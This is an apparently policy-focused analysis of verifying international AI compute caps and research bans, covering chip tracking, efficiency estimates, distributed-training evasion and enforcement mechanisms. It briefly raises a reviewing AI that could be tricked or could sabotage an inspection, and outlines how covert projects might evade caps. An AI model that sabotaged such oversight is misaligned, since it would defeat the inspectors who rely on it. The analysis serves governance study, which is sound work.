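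*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, divides verification into six layers. These draw on evidence from the chips themselves, from equipment around them, such as network taps and power sensors, and from people, including whistleblowers. Using several kinds of evidence is useful when the inspected party may be a powerful state, because one faulty sensor or one employee's false statement need not ruin the whole inspection.

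### Which methods are ready?

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated how long governments would need to prepare various ways of locating chips. They rated all the methods in this table as highly feasible.

| Method | Estimated preparation time |
|---|---|
| Register of chip owners and locations | Under 1 year |
| Physical inspections that count and identify chips | Under 1 year |
| Satellite images of data centres | Under 1 year |
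| Joint monitoring of what enters and leaves a data centre | Under 2 years |
| Chips that prove their location by how fast they answer signals | 2–4 years |
| Seals or packaging that reveal tampering with a chip | 1–5 years |

Governments could soon check a limit on computing power using methods that require people on site, but remote inspection would require better hardware. For example, a chip that reports its location identifies itself with a secret digital key. If the chip's owner could extract the key, another chip could answer in its place. Nvidia's H100 has such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that it is secure against the most capable governments.

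Designing more secure chips would take at least two years. It might be quicker to put existing chips in tamper-proof enclosures, each with a simpler processor that checks what the chip is doing. Scher and Thiergart estimated that these devices would take one or two years to develop, then another year to manufacture and install. The estimates are now almost two years old, and the work may not have started on time. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on secure monitoring inside chips and still thought developing it would take two to five years.

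Scher and Thiergart conclude that most of the methods they examined need years of research, but that physical access can often make up for missing technology. Countries could begin with inspectors, cameras and seals. But these methods expose the most to a rival, so verification would be most intrusive at the start of an agreement, when trust is lowest.

### What happens after a breach?

Under the draft treaty, if the United States suspected that China had an undeclared data centre, it would notify China. China would have 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain. The United States could then ask for a challenge inspection, and if the treaty's Executive Council approved, China would have to open the site within 24 hours.

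The council would at first consist of the United States and China, and it would decide by consensus. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own sites or a formal finding that it had broken the agreement. A refusal would look suspicious, but the procedure would include no further step.

The draft deals with this by letting countries act on their own evidence. They would begin with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, they could sabotage a project by cyberattack or destroy its hardware by force, and the council would review their action afterwards. The threat of this might deter a small country. Whether the United States or China would believe such a threat from the other is a political question, and better sensors wouldn't resolve it.

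An open breach is a different problem because nobody has to detect it. A country that expelled the inspectors from a data centre with 100,000 H100s could pass the draft's cap in about three hours and match the compute used for Grok 4, the largest known training run, in about two months. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving chips in existence makes such a breakout faster. If countries destroyed their chips and the factories that make them, a country that wanted to cheat might need a decade or more to rebuild, but everyone would also lose the benefits of today's AI.

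They therefore prefer to keep the chips and monitor them. They also mention stronger safeguards that the draft leaves out, such as switches that would let each superpower permanently disable the other's chips, or chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences. These would cut the response time from weeks to minutes, but a government would have to accept that a rival could turn off its data centres, even in a dispute unrelated to AI.

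### Why do the proposed caps differ by a factor of 1,000?

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight sources, four of which specify a cap: the draft treaty, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025). The last column of the table shows roughly how many H100s would reach each cap in a year, assuming the same efficiency as before.

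| Proposal | Licence or monitoring from (FLOP) | Cap (FLOP) | H100s needed to reach the cap in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² | 10²⁴ | 32 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None given | 10²⁵ | 320 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | 32,000 |
| Aguirre | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | 32,000 |

Some of the spread follows from what each cap would do, though Koopmanschap and Barten don't explain it. A cap of 10²⁷ is about twice the compute used for Grok 4, so it would restrict future models but allow every publicly known one. The draft treaty's cap would forbid developers from repeating many of their past training runs. Scher and colleagues chose it because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and they think a cap that is too high would do far more harm than one that is too low. They also wanted a margin for better algorithms. At the threefold yearly efficiency gain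 they cite, a factor of 1,000 equals a little over six years of progress.

The higher caps are also stricter than they look. Both proposals would require a licence for runs of 10²⁵ FLOP or more, so a regulator could refuse a run well below the cap. Both would also limit speed. Miotti and colleagues would forbid more than 10¹⁹ operations a second, so a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take over three years. Aguirre's limit is ten times higher and would allow the same run in about four months.

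A lower cap also requires better inspection. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s, near the limit of what satellites can reliably find, would need more than three years to break a cap of 10²⁷ but little more than a day to break the draft treaty's cap. A government that expects danger only from much larger models could therefore agree to a cap that is fairly easy to police. A government that thinks today's models are already close to dangerous needs a lower cap, and enforcing it would depend almost entirely on chip tracking and informants because satellites would be of little use.

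### How does a compute limit do on the five tests?

The main strength of a limit on computing power is that it can be defined fairly precisely. The draft specifies what counts as training, how to count operations at different levels of numerical precision, and how fast the link between separate machines must be for them to count as one cluster. Some definitions are still unclear. For example, no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, so the draft sets the limit on a cluster's total capacity. Even so, rival governments looking at the same records could usually agree on whether a training run had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP.

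Inspectors can detect violations of a compute limit well at large facilities and among new chips, but poorly at small facilities and among chips already in circulation. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work into tracking new chips, monitoring declared ones and finding hidden ones, and they expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the cap falls. Monitoring is also hard to accept, because a developer that wants permission for a medium-sized run would have to show its code to a rival government's inspectors. The draft forbids inspectors to take away storage devices or data, but they would still remember the code they had read.

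The main weakness of a compute cap is that it slows down everything that needs a large training run, whether the result would be a better tool for medical research or a better weapon. The draft allows exemptions for medicine, self-driving vehicles and safety tests, and people could go on using existing models. But Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would forgo useful AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and give up the technological lead of the United States, one of the two countries whose consent matters most. A cap also raises the reward for cheating, since a developer that secretly trained a much larger model would be competing with rivals who had all stopped. Scher and colleagues say that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt.

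Developers can't avoid a compute limit by switching to a substitute, since nothing replaces chips, but better methods would gradually weaken the limit. Sastry and colleagues add that some specialised models may be dangerous despite needing little compute, and a cap on large training runs would miss these from the start.

An agreement could start with only a few countries, because chip production is concentrated. If the United States, China and the few places that make the chips and the chipmaking machines agreed, they could refuse to supply anyone who stayed out. Access to chips would give other countries a reason to sign even if they didn't believe that AI is dangerous. This advantage shrinks with a lower cap. Few organisations could gather the 32,000 H100s needed to break a cap of 10²⁷ within a year, but the 32 needed to break a cap of 10²⁴ would have cost about a million dollars in 2025,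 which many companies and universities could afford.

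## How long would a limit on computing power hold?

Better methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so a fixed cap permits more capable models every year. The faster algorithmic efficiency grows, the sooner the cap becomes useless.

The best-known estimate is also among the lowest. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a fall of about threefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a later study with the same lead author, put the rate at about sixfold a year. Aaron Scher, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and co-wrote the draft treaty, estimated between 16-fold and 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025 in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress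 Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025).

If efficiency grows by a factor g each year, a model that takes F FLOP today will take F/gᵗ after t years. A run at the cap will then achieve as much as a run gᵗ times larger would achieve with today's methods. The cap therefore admits ten times as much effective training after

t = ln 10 / ln g years.

The last column of the table applies the same formula to a factor of 500, which is the ratio of the computation used to train Grok 4 to the draft treaty's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

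| Estimate | Yearly gain (g) | Tenfold after | 500-fold after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | 2.1 years | 5.7 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 | 1.3 years | 3.5 years |
| MIRI, lower figure | 16 | 0.8 years | 2.2 years |
| MIRI, higher figure | 60 | 0.6 years | 1.5 years |

### Why do the estimates differ?

The 2024 study covers only pretraining, the main run in which a model learns from a large body of data. The other two also include some of the gains from post-training, which have been large since reasoning models appeared. But much of the difference between the three comes from limited data and from the statistics.

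In the 2025 study, Ho and colleagues first put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as follows:

C = k log F + b

Here k is how much capability rises with extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes that shared the same training recipe. With k at 0.168 and Δb at 0.297, the compute needed falls about sixfold a year. But only three families of models were suitable for estimating k, all from Meta's LLaMA series, and the result depends heavily on which one is used. LLaMA 2 implies a fourfold yearly gain and LLaMA 3.1 a twentyfold one. The full range runs from no gain to a fiftyfold one.

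The same study gives a rough idea of how much a cap would slow AI down. Frontier models gained 0.55 points a year on its scale. With training compute held constant, better methods would have added about 0.3 points a year. GPT-5 scored 1.05 points more than the original GPT-4, so developers who couldn't increase their compute would need about three and a half years for an improvement of that size, instead of about two. The fixed-compute rate is uncertain (0.1 to 0.5 points a year), so it could take them anywhere from two to ten years.

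In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher used a simpler method. For each of several scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which averages ten benchmarks, he tracked how the smallest training run that reached that score shrank over time. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by his own judgement was about 60-fold. Results for individual scores ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold, which a commenter on the forum version took as a sign that the method is unreliable. Scher doesn't fully trust it either, and his overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold.

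Yet the two made similar forecasts. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, nearly four times the draft treaty's cap. The commenter predicted that within a year someone would match its score with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, well under the cap, and Scher thought this quite likely. The commenter added that such forecasts overstate real progress, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks.

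Scher's figures also describe only how fast the compute needed to match an existing model falls. One reason it falls is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a stronger one, called the teacher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. But distillation doesn't take a model beyond the best available teacher, so developers under a worldwide cap could use it to approach today's frontier but not to pass it. The 60-fold rate is therefore probably much too high for progress beyond today's frontier.

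The essay's author, who worked on the 2024 estimate, calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and guesses that efficiency grows about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a lower range of two- to sixfold, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Amodei's 2025 guess of about fourfold.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that one developer may need up to 61 times as much compute as another to reach the same capability. At a threefold efficiency gain per year, that gap equals nearly four years of progress. If less efficient developers learned the leaders' methods, for instance by hiring their staff, models under the cap would improve without any new discoveries.

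### Would a cap slow the algorithms too?

The calculation above assumes that methods improve at the same rate whether or not developers can scale up. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to doubt this. The researchers removed the field's main improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed to perform equally well. Most of the improvements had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and together they had reduced it by less than a factor of ten. The 2024 study had implied a total reduction of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

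To find the rest, they trained transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM at one level of performance and 29 times less at a more demanding level. Extrapolating to the compute of a notable 2023 model, about 10²² FLOP, they could account for a total gain of 3,360 times. The switch to transformers and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data together supplied a factor of about 1,300. The other improvements they counted supplied a factor of 2.6.

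Under a cap on computing power, efficiency gains that depend on increasing scale would stop growing. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calculates that a scale-independent gain of 2.6 times over those eleven years amounts to about 9% a year. At that rate, if nothing else improved, it would take about 26 years for the same cap to allow ten times as much effective training.

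A cap might also make new methods harder to find. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method that works well at scale can look unremarkable in a small experiment, so researchers may overlook it. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reviewed past advances and found that the largest ones needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

However, 26 years is almost certainly too long. The experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, and the results for 2023 extrapolate across several orders of magnitude. The experiments also did not cover training data, post-training or anything invented since 2023. According to Epoch AI's essay, better data probably explains a large share of recent progress, since models improved in the year before the essay without much growth in training compute.

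A cap would also change developers' incentives. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers found methods suited to large runs because they were planning large runs. If they expected compute to stay limited, they might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. They would have plenty of compute for the search. A data centre with 10,000 H100s could run about 7,700 experiments of 10²² FLOP each in 90 days, none of which would exceed the draft treaty's approval threshold.

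Gundlach and colleagues provide decent evidence that a cap on computing power would slow algorithmic progress, but little evidence of how large the slowdown would be. A government that relied on the slowdown would be betting that researchers couldn't adapt to the cap.

### Inference and scattered training

Developers can also improve a model's results after training it. A reasoning model does better if it writes a longer chain of thought, or tries a problem many times and keeps the best answer. Both methods use inference compute, which a cap on training compute doesn't limit. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, or roughly two years of progress at a threefold yearly gain.

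A developer that relies on inference pays for computing power again with every answer. This cost matters for a product with millions of users, but less for a government with a few valuable problems, such as finding flaws in a rival's software. The supply of chips is also growing. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter rises 2.5-fold a year. Inspectors could see these chips in a monitored data centre, but the bandwidth limits that would stop the chips from training a large model are designed to allow inference.

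Inference can also produce training data. When a large model generates the data for a smaller one, developers usually count only the compute used to train the smaller model. A cap based on that count would miss much of the compute involved. Scher and Thiergart accept that international rules may eventually have to focus on inference or post-training.

Developers can also get around a cap by spreading one training run over several sites. Newer methods make this easier by letting each site work alone for longer between updates. Kryć, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish runs spread across several clusters from runs that rely on hardware contributed by a community. They warn that both could make it easier to keep each piece of hardware below a regulatory threshold.

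Fifty clusters of 16 H100s, each too small to need registration under the draft treaty, would have cost about $25 million in 2025. Together they could reach the cap in about two weeks, or somewhat longer allowing for slow connections. The training run would still be illegal, and its owner would have to obtain 800 H100s without anyone noticing. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) argues that regulators must plan for this kind of evasion from the start.

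### What do export controls show?

The U.S. controls on chip exports to China, in force since October 2022, show how much work it takes to restrict a country's access to chips. They are an imperfect guide to a limit both countries accept, because China never agreed to them and has strong reasons to evade them.

*A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 Cairo Review essay by a critic of US chip export controls, describes repeated revisions to them. Washington changed the performance limits that determine which chips it controls, then added more manufacturing equipment and many more Chinese companies. Nvidia designed the H20 chip to comply with the limits, but in April 2025 the United States banned its export to China too. The AI Diffusion Framework was meant to stop Chinese firms from getting restricted chips through other countries, but the government withdrew it that May. Washington later loosened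 its restrictions on the H20 and the more powerful H200.

The draft treaty would avoid part of this problem because it limits the total capacity of a cluster, so a developer would gain nothing by using a larger number of weaker chips. It would also make reversals harder, because a government can relax its own export controls whenever its priorities change but would breach the treaty if it relaxed the joint cap alone.

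Keeping the supplier countries together has also been difficult. According to the essay, Japan and the Netherlands joined the controls unwillingly and still resist parts of them. China retaliated with restrictions on critical minerals and rare earths. Supplier countries might object less to limits that China had accepted, since they would have less reason to fear retaliation.

It is hard to tell how well the controls have worked. Identified Chinese owners hold less than 6% of the frontier AI chips in the worldwide count that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, but the count doesn't show how many chips China would have bought without the controls. It also doesn't show how many have been smuggled, because some of the chips with small or unknown owners could be in China.

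The essay cites DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models as evidence that Chinese firms can build advanced AI despite the controls. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark replied that DeepSeek might be a closer competitor if it had as much compute as it wanted. Both claims could be true. R1 used less than a hundredth as much training compute as Grok 4, so it is better evidence about how far a developer can get with limited compute than about whether the controls kept chips out.

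Export controls also give China a reason to make its own chips, and the essay describes Huawei's efforts to rebuild the whole supply chain at home. The more China succeeds, the more a future cap would have to depend on inspections inside China rather than on a few foreign suppliers. A joint agreement that let China buy foreign chips would weaken its incentive to make them, though it might still want its own supply in case the agreement collapsed.

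### What would a lasting cap need?

Governments could lower the cap as methods improve, and the agreement Scher and colleagues propose would let the parties change its thresholds after it takes effect. To keep pace, the cap would have to fall by the same factor g every year. The United States and China would have to agree on each cut, and the estimates of g leave much room for dispute.

The limit on unregistered chips would have to fall as well. After two years of threefold annual cuts to the training cap, 16 H100s could exceed it in under three months instead of two years. To restore the original margin, the parties would have to lower the limit from 16 chips to about two. With sixfold cuts, the limit would have to be less than half a chip. *The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that if algorithmic progress continues unabated, governing AI through compute will probably become infeasible at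 some point, for example once a single consumer graphics card can train a catastrophically dangerous model. *Is a pause enforceable?* suggests that every policy may break down at some point, when training runs become too small to police.

The parties could also slow efficiency gains by restricting research, as the draft treaty would. If restrictions reduced the yearly gain from sixfold to twofold, the effective training possible under the cap would take 3.3 years to grow tenfold, instead of 1.3. Restrictions could be useful without stopping all progress, but the parties would have to agree on which research to forbid and find ways to detect it.

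Parties that want only a short delay could set an end date instead. On the two lower estimates, a cap would loosen threefold or sixfold over one year, and negotiators could allow for this by setting the cap that much lower at the start. Over five years, they would have to set it 243 or nearly 7,800 times lower. The parties would also need a plan for when the cap ended, since developers could then apply everything they had learned to much larger runs.

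## Can a ban on a kind of AI research be defined and checked?

A fixed cap on training compute becomes less effective as methods improve, so the draft treaty would also restrict research that improves those methods. Scher and colleagues call this controversial and "normally a bad idea", but they see no other way to make a halt last. A government that agreed would have to define the forbidden research and check whether anyone was doing it on equipment no bigger than a single server.

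### What would the draft treaty forbid?

The draft restricts four kinds of research: better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across sites so that it escapes monitoring, better ways to make AI chips, and better chip designs. A technical body would classify restricted research as controlled or prohibited. Controlled research could continue, but governments would monitor it and open it to the body's reviewers. Nobody could do prohibited research, and member states couldn't fund, host, teach or publish it. Aaron Scher's later work uses the term "banned research" for this class. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay unrestricted as long as it didn't advance general capabilities.

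The rule on training methods applies to improvements that would "significantly" raise capabilities or "dramatically" cut the compute required. Reviewers would have trouble applying it in advance, since small tests may not show how valuable a method is at scale. The draft's approved list of methods for runs above 10²² FLOP is easier to apply, because an inspector only has to check whether a method is on the list, not judge how much it helps. But the list is also broader, since it forbids every new method until somebody approves it.

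Restrictions on data raise similar problems. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) gives examples of possible rules without taking a position on what an agreement should prohibit. One rule would limit code to 5% of a model's training data, to make the model worse at automating AI research. The table shows how negotiators might word four restraints. The wording for distributed training is only an illustration and uses the connection speed above which the draft treats separate machines as one cluster.

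| Restraint | What a rule could forbid | What would stay unclear |
|---|---|---|
| New training algorithms | Unlisted methods in runs above 10²² FLOP | When a modified method becomes a new one |
| Distributed training | Methods designed to work over links slower than 25 Gbit/s | How to treat a company that only wants to link its own data centres |
| Synthetic data | More than a set share of AI-generated data, or data from unapproved models | Text that people wrote with AI help, or whose origin nobody knows |
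| Training data rich in code | More than 5% code | What counts as code |

The code rule looks the most precise, but it would still let a developer include 100 billion tokens of code in a training set of 2 trillion tokens. Scher would therefore also require the finished model to score below some threshold on tests of AI research ability. Evaluators can't yet put a reliable upper limit on what a model can do, so a low score would be weak reassurance. These limits would also make models worse at ordinary programming, which many customers pay for.

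Each of these restraints covers a family of methods, whereas a ban on opaque recurrence would prohibit one feature of a model's design.

### How much research fits on eight chips?

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett tried to measure how much computing power researchers use to find better methods. Barnett works at MIRI and co-wrote the draft treaty. He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each, he added up the compute used to train every model for the original paper and, where he could, recorded the hardware used. About half of the innovations took less than 10²¹ FLOP, roughly what OpenAI used to train GPT-2, and about half needed less hardware than eight H100s.

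An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second at the precision the draft uses for counting, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, a server with eight H100s would perform 10²¹ operations in under four days but need about ten years to reach the draft's cap of 10²⁴. The draft's thresholds are based on a more optimistic rate, which would shorten these times to a day and a half and four years. A team with one server can therefore test many ideas, although it can't train a large model.

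Even strict registration rules would miss such a team. The draft's limit is 16 unmonitored H100s, though Scher and colleagues say it might have to fall to eight. *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips*, a web page accompanying Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also suggests letting individuals own no more than eight unmonitored. A team with eight would comply with either limit, and the chips would cost about $240,000 on the page's figures. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size.

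Barnett's full list makes small teams look less important than his headline figure does. The 18 innovations that took less than 10²¹ FLOP all date from 2023 or earlier. All eight from 2024 took more, and seven of those took at least 6.6 × 10²² FLOP, or about eight months on eight H100s. Six or seven of the 18 used more hardware than eight H100s, mostly because they were techniques for dividing a training run among many chips. Ten to twelve innovations, roughly a third of the list, stayed within both the 10²¹ FLOP and eight-H100 limits.

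*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports, for example, that DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, while a Llama 3.1 model that performed no better took 30.8 million on superior chips, though some people doubt DeepSeek's numbers. The paper credits part of the saving to two methods, multi-head latent attention and a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the model for each token. Barnett estimates that DeepSeek's experiments took 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP for the first method and 1.2 × 10²³ for the second. Either set of experiments would have occupied eight H100s for more than a year.

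Researchers may have used more compute than they needed because they had the chips, and Barnett expects them to use less under a cap. But his totals leave out failed attempts, because he could count only published experiments. He also had no access to the internal methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and he didn't study post-training. In his sample, the compute used to develop new methods grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the median innovation that takes a meaningful amount of compute would need 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, and small teams would fall further behind.

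But none of the 36 innovations took as much as 10²⁴ FLOP in total, so the draft's training cap wouldn't have ruled out the published experiments behind any of them. This supports Barnett's conclusion that caps alone are unlikely to slow the discovery of new methods dramatically. It is less clear whether researchers under a cap could tell which discoveries were useful. Scher cites industry reports that many ideas do well in small experiments and poorly in large ones, and the scaling results of Gundlach and colleagues also suggest this.

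### Who would break a ban, and who would notice?

Scher considers three kinds of violator. A state might run a secret project with hidden data centres and professional security. A company that inspectors know about and that generally obeys the law, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, might break the ban during permitted work. Rogue academics might continue banned research out of conviction, with little money, but Scher expects them to make slow progress unless they find an entirely new approach to AI.

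He lists 28 mechanisms for dealing with them, in four groups.

| Target | Mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, sting operations |
| Declared organisations | 12 | AI review of code, resident auditors, review of papers before publication |
| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training runs, classifiers that read what users ask a model and what it answers |
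| Spread of models and knowledge | 3 | Better security for model weights and algorithms |

Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would do the most against covert projects. One U.S. programme gives people who report securities fraud 10–30% of the penalties the government collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Parties to an AI treaty could copy this and add asylum for the whistleblower's family. The small number of people who can do the forbidden work also helps. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the leading AI companies at about 5,000, with perhaps a few hundred critical to frontier development. Their draft would let inspectors interview researchers and keep track of where they work. A covert project would have to recruit from this group without anyone noticing or talking. But others could learn the skills, and top AI conferences draw about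 70,000 people.

For declared organisations, Scher prefers software to human inspectors. An AI could read a company's code and experiment logs and report only that a file contains a new training algorithm, not how the algorithm works. A similar system could read the questions and answers passing through a company's models to catch an AI doing forbidden research. AI companies already screen this traffic for other kinds of misuse, so adding another category would be fairly easy. It would be much harder to prove to a rival government that the screening covers everything, that nobody has tricked the reviewing AI, and that the reviewing AI isn't sabotaging the inspection.

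The law would also deter people who were never going to be caught. Scher's informal guess is that effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, as investors withdrew and most researchers obeyed. With the sixfold yearly efficiency gain from the 2025 estimate, a cap loosens tenfold in 1.3 years. If progress fell exactly in line with effort, a cut to 10% would extend that to 13 years. The delay would probably be shorter, because the remaining researchers could start with the most promising ideas. Scher calls his guess speculative and says it depends on how credible enforcement is. He is also unsure how easily countries could verify research restrictions.

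### Catching a secret discovery when it grows

A cap on chips makes a research ban easier to enforce. Suppose a team with eight unregistered H100s finds a much better training algorithm. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take ten years on those chips, so the team would have to wait or move to a larger cluster. There, under the draft treaty, inspectors review training code before a run starts. If they find a previously unknown method that isn't on the approved list, the inspectors can stop the run, and they have evidence that somebody did forbidden research.

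Scher considers this review one of his most valuable mechanisms. Inspectors could catch the team when it tried to use the result at scale, even if they had missed the research itself. The review also gives a law-abiding company less reason to do secret research, since it couldn't use the results in its main products.

The review fails against a violator with enough hidden chips. A hundred H100s, which governments might struggle to find, would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under ten months, and a large secret facility would need only days. A big enough discovery would also weaken the review. If a new algorithm cut the compute needed by a factor of ten, the original team could do in one year on its own server what would otherwise take ten. And because the approved list covers training, it wouldn't catch a better way of prompting a finished model. Scher suggests testing models for unexplained capability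 gains, which would at least show inspectors where to look if the developer let them test the model.

### Would openness work better?

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, takes nearly the opposite approach. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group's Plan A would delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, forcing AI companies to be more transparent, and spreading power among more companies and countries. The United States and China would let each other see all AI research, then negotiate bans on whatever looked dangerous.

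Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, a blog post by an employee of the AI evaluation organisation METR, argues that full transparency about research would make rules easier to write and enforce. Negotiators wouldn't have to foresee every loophole, because researchers at rival companies would see a suspicious practice as it happened and could object. Under current norms, METR has to justify each question it asks a company by linking it to a specific risk. When it prepared a report on the risk of losing control of AI, it couldn't simply ask companies to describe their training process in detail.

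The post concedes that companies would have to give up extremely valuable trade secrets, and that the United States would have to give up much of its lead over China. Openness would also let covert projects use every new method without publishing their own. A party that chose this approach would therefore depend even more on controlling chips. The draft treaty's secrecy, by contrast, slows the spread of dangerous methods but leaves fewer people able to tell whether somebody is using one.

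### What would a ban cost in freedom?

Several of the 28 mechanisms would worry people with no interest in AI. They include monitoring software on researchers' computers, sting operations and lie detectors, which scientists haven't shown to be reliable for screening. Scher warns that governments could misuse such tools for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Scher and colleagues reply that a race is the greater threat to liberty, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it. That will persuade few people who doubt that superintelligence is close, since they would be accepting definite surveillance to prevent a danger they consider speculative. The treaty could leave out the most intrusive tools, though, and whistleblowing, which Scher rates highly, intrudes very little.

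A ban would limit free inquiry even if every inspector behaved well. Researchers would have to register some projects before starting them, and Scher admits that it is inherently difficult to predict what research will lead to. The boundary would be especially hard to draw around safety research. *If Anyone Builds It* warns that studying the inner workings of existing models could lead to more efficient algorithms. Safety researchers study the same inner workings to learn whether a model is deceiving its users, so a cautious reviewer might restrict both kinds of work.

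In the United States, free speech law is a further obstacle. Mark and Scher conclude in *Governing AI R&D* (2025) that the First Amendment protects academic AI research and probably protects commercial research too, though perhaps less strongly. If the government classified research to stop its publication, courts would treat this as a "classic prior restraint" and presume it unconstitutional. The government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. That would be hard to show for a modest efficiency gain whose danger lies in what others might later build with it.

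The precedents do not settle whether the US government can restrict the publication of technical information. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State* (1996), a federal district court sided with an academic who objected to needing a licence to publish encryption software, but the Supreme Court never heard the case. The Atomic Energy Act makes information about nuclear weapon design secret by default, even if a private citizen works it out. Courts have never decided whether that is constitutional, because the government dropped a 1979 case that might have tested it.

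Mark and Scher are more optimistic about a licensing system for training and releasing models. The First Amendment probably doesn't protect model weights, and even if it did, courts would probably accept licensing with proper procedures. So a rule about which methods a developer may use in a large training run looks more likely to survive a court challenge than a rule about what a researcher may publish. Congress would still have to pass a new law, and the agency maintaining the approved list might struggle to keep up with the technology.

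### What if the researcher is an AI?

Whistleblowers and interviews are useful because AI research needs skilled people, who may reveal what they know. If an AI could do the research, a covert project could run many copies of it and would need only chips, a capable model and a few trusted staff. This source of evidence would then be lost. Scher wrote in June 2026 that humans still mattered in AI research, but he expects AI systems to do a substantial share of the work, and perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect.

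Scher considers hidden data centres the hardest problem for verification, and automated research would make it worse. The same chips could run the AI that devises an experiment and then the experiment itself. Some small models may run on consumer hardware. Governments could try to keep violators from getting capable models by guarding the models' weights, but Scher doubts that company security would withstand a well-resourced state.

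Automation would also weaken one objection to monitoring, because reading everything an AI writes on a declared cluster raises fewer legal and moral problems than watching a person. It could also reveal research that a human would have kept in their head. Automation would therefore make declared companies easier to police, but it would make covert projects harder to find.

The draft treaty relies on a more optimistic assumption. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, existing AIs didn't obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much through inference alone. If they can by the time an agreement begins, the parties would have to monitor what existing models do as well as the training of new ones, and governments would have lost some of the benefit of acting early.

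### Research bans on the five tests

A treaty could ban certain research everywhere, or it could ban developers from using new methods in large training runs. The draft would do both, but the two bans differ greatly in how well they would work.

| Test | Ban on doing the research | Ban on new methods in large runs |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Hard, because it depends on what an idea might lead to | Easier, because a method is on the list or it isn't |
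| Detection | Poor for small teams, better for known companies | Good on monitored chips, absent on hidden ones |
| Cost of compliance | Limits on publishing, teaching and some safety research | Slower improvement, and developers must show inspectors their code |
| Substitutes | Many if the ban names methods, few if it is broad | Few, because every unlisted method is forbidden |
| Who must join | Every country where a small expert team could work | Every country with large clusters |

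The ban on use does better on most of the tests, but only because it relies on the same control over computing power as the cap. Nobody could enforce it without a register of chips and inspectors at the large clusters. Like the cap, it also gets weaker as methods improve.

The ban on research is much harder to enforce, but the parties may still want it because discoveries accumulate. If researchers could develop new methods freely and only their use in large runs were illegal, a country could collect them for years without breaking the treaty. Suppose these methods cut the compute needed by a factor of 100. If the country then withdrew and expelled the inspectors, a run at the old cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve as much as a 10²⁶ FLOP run using approved methods. The other parties would have less time to respond than they had estimated from its chip count.

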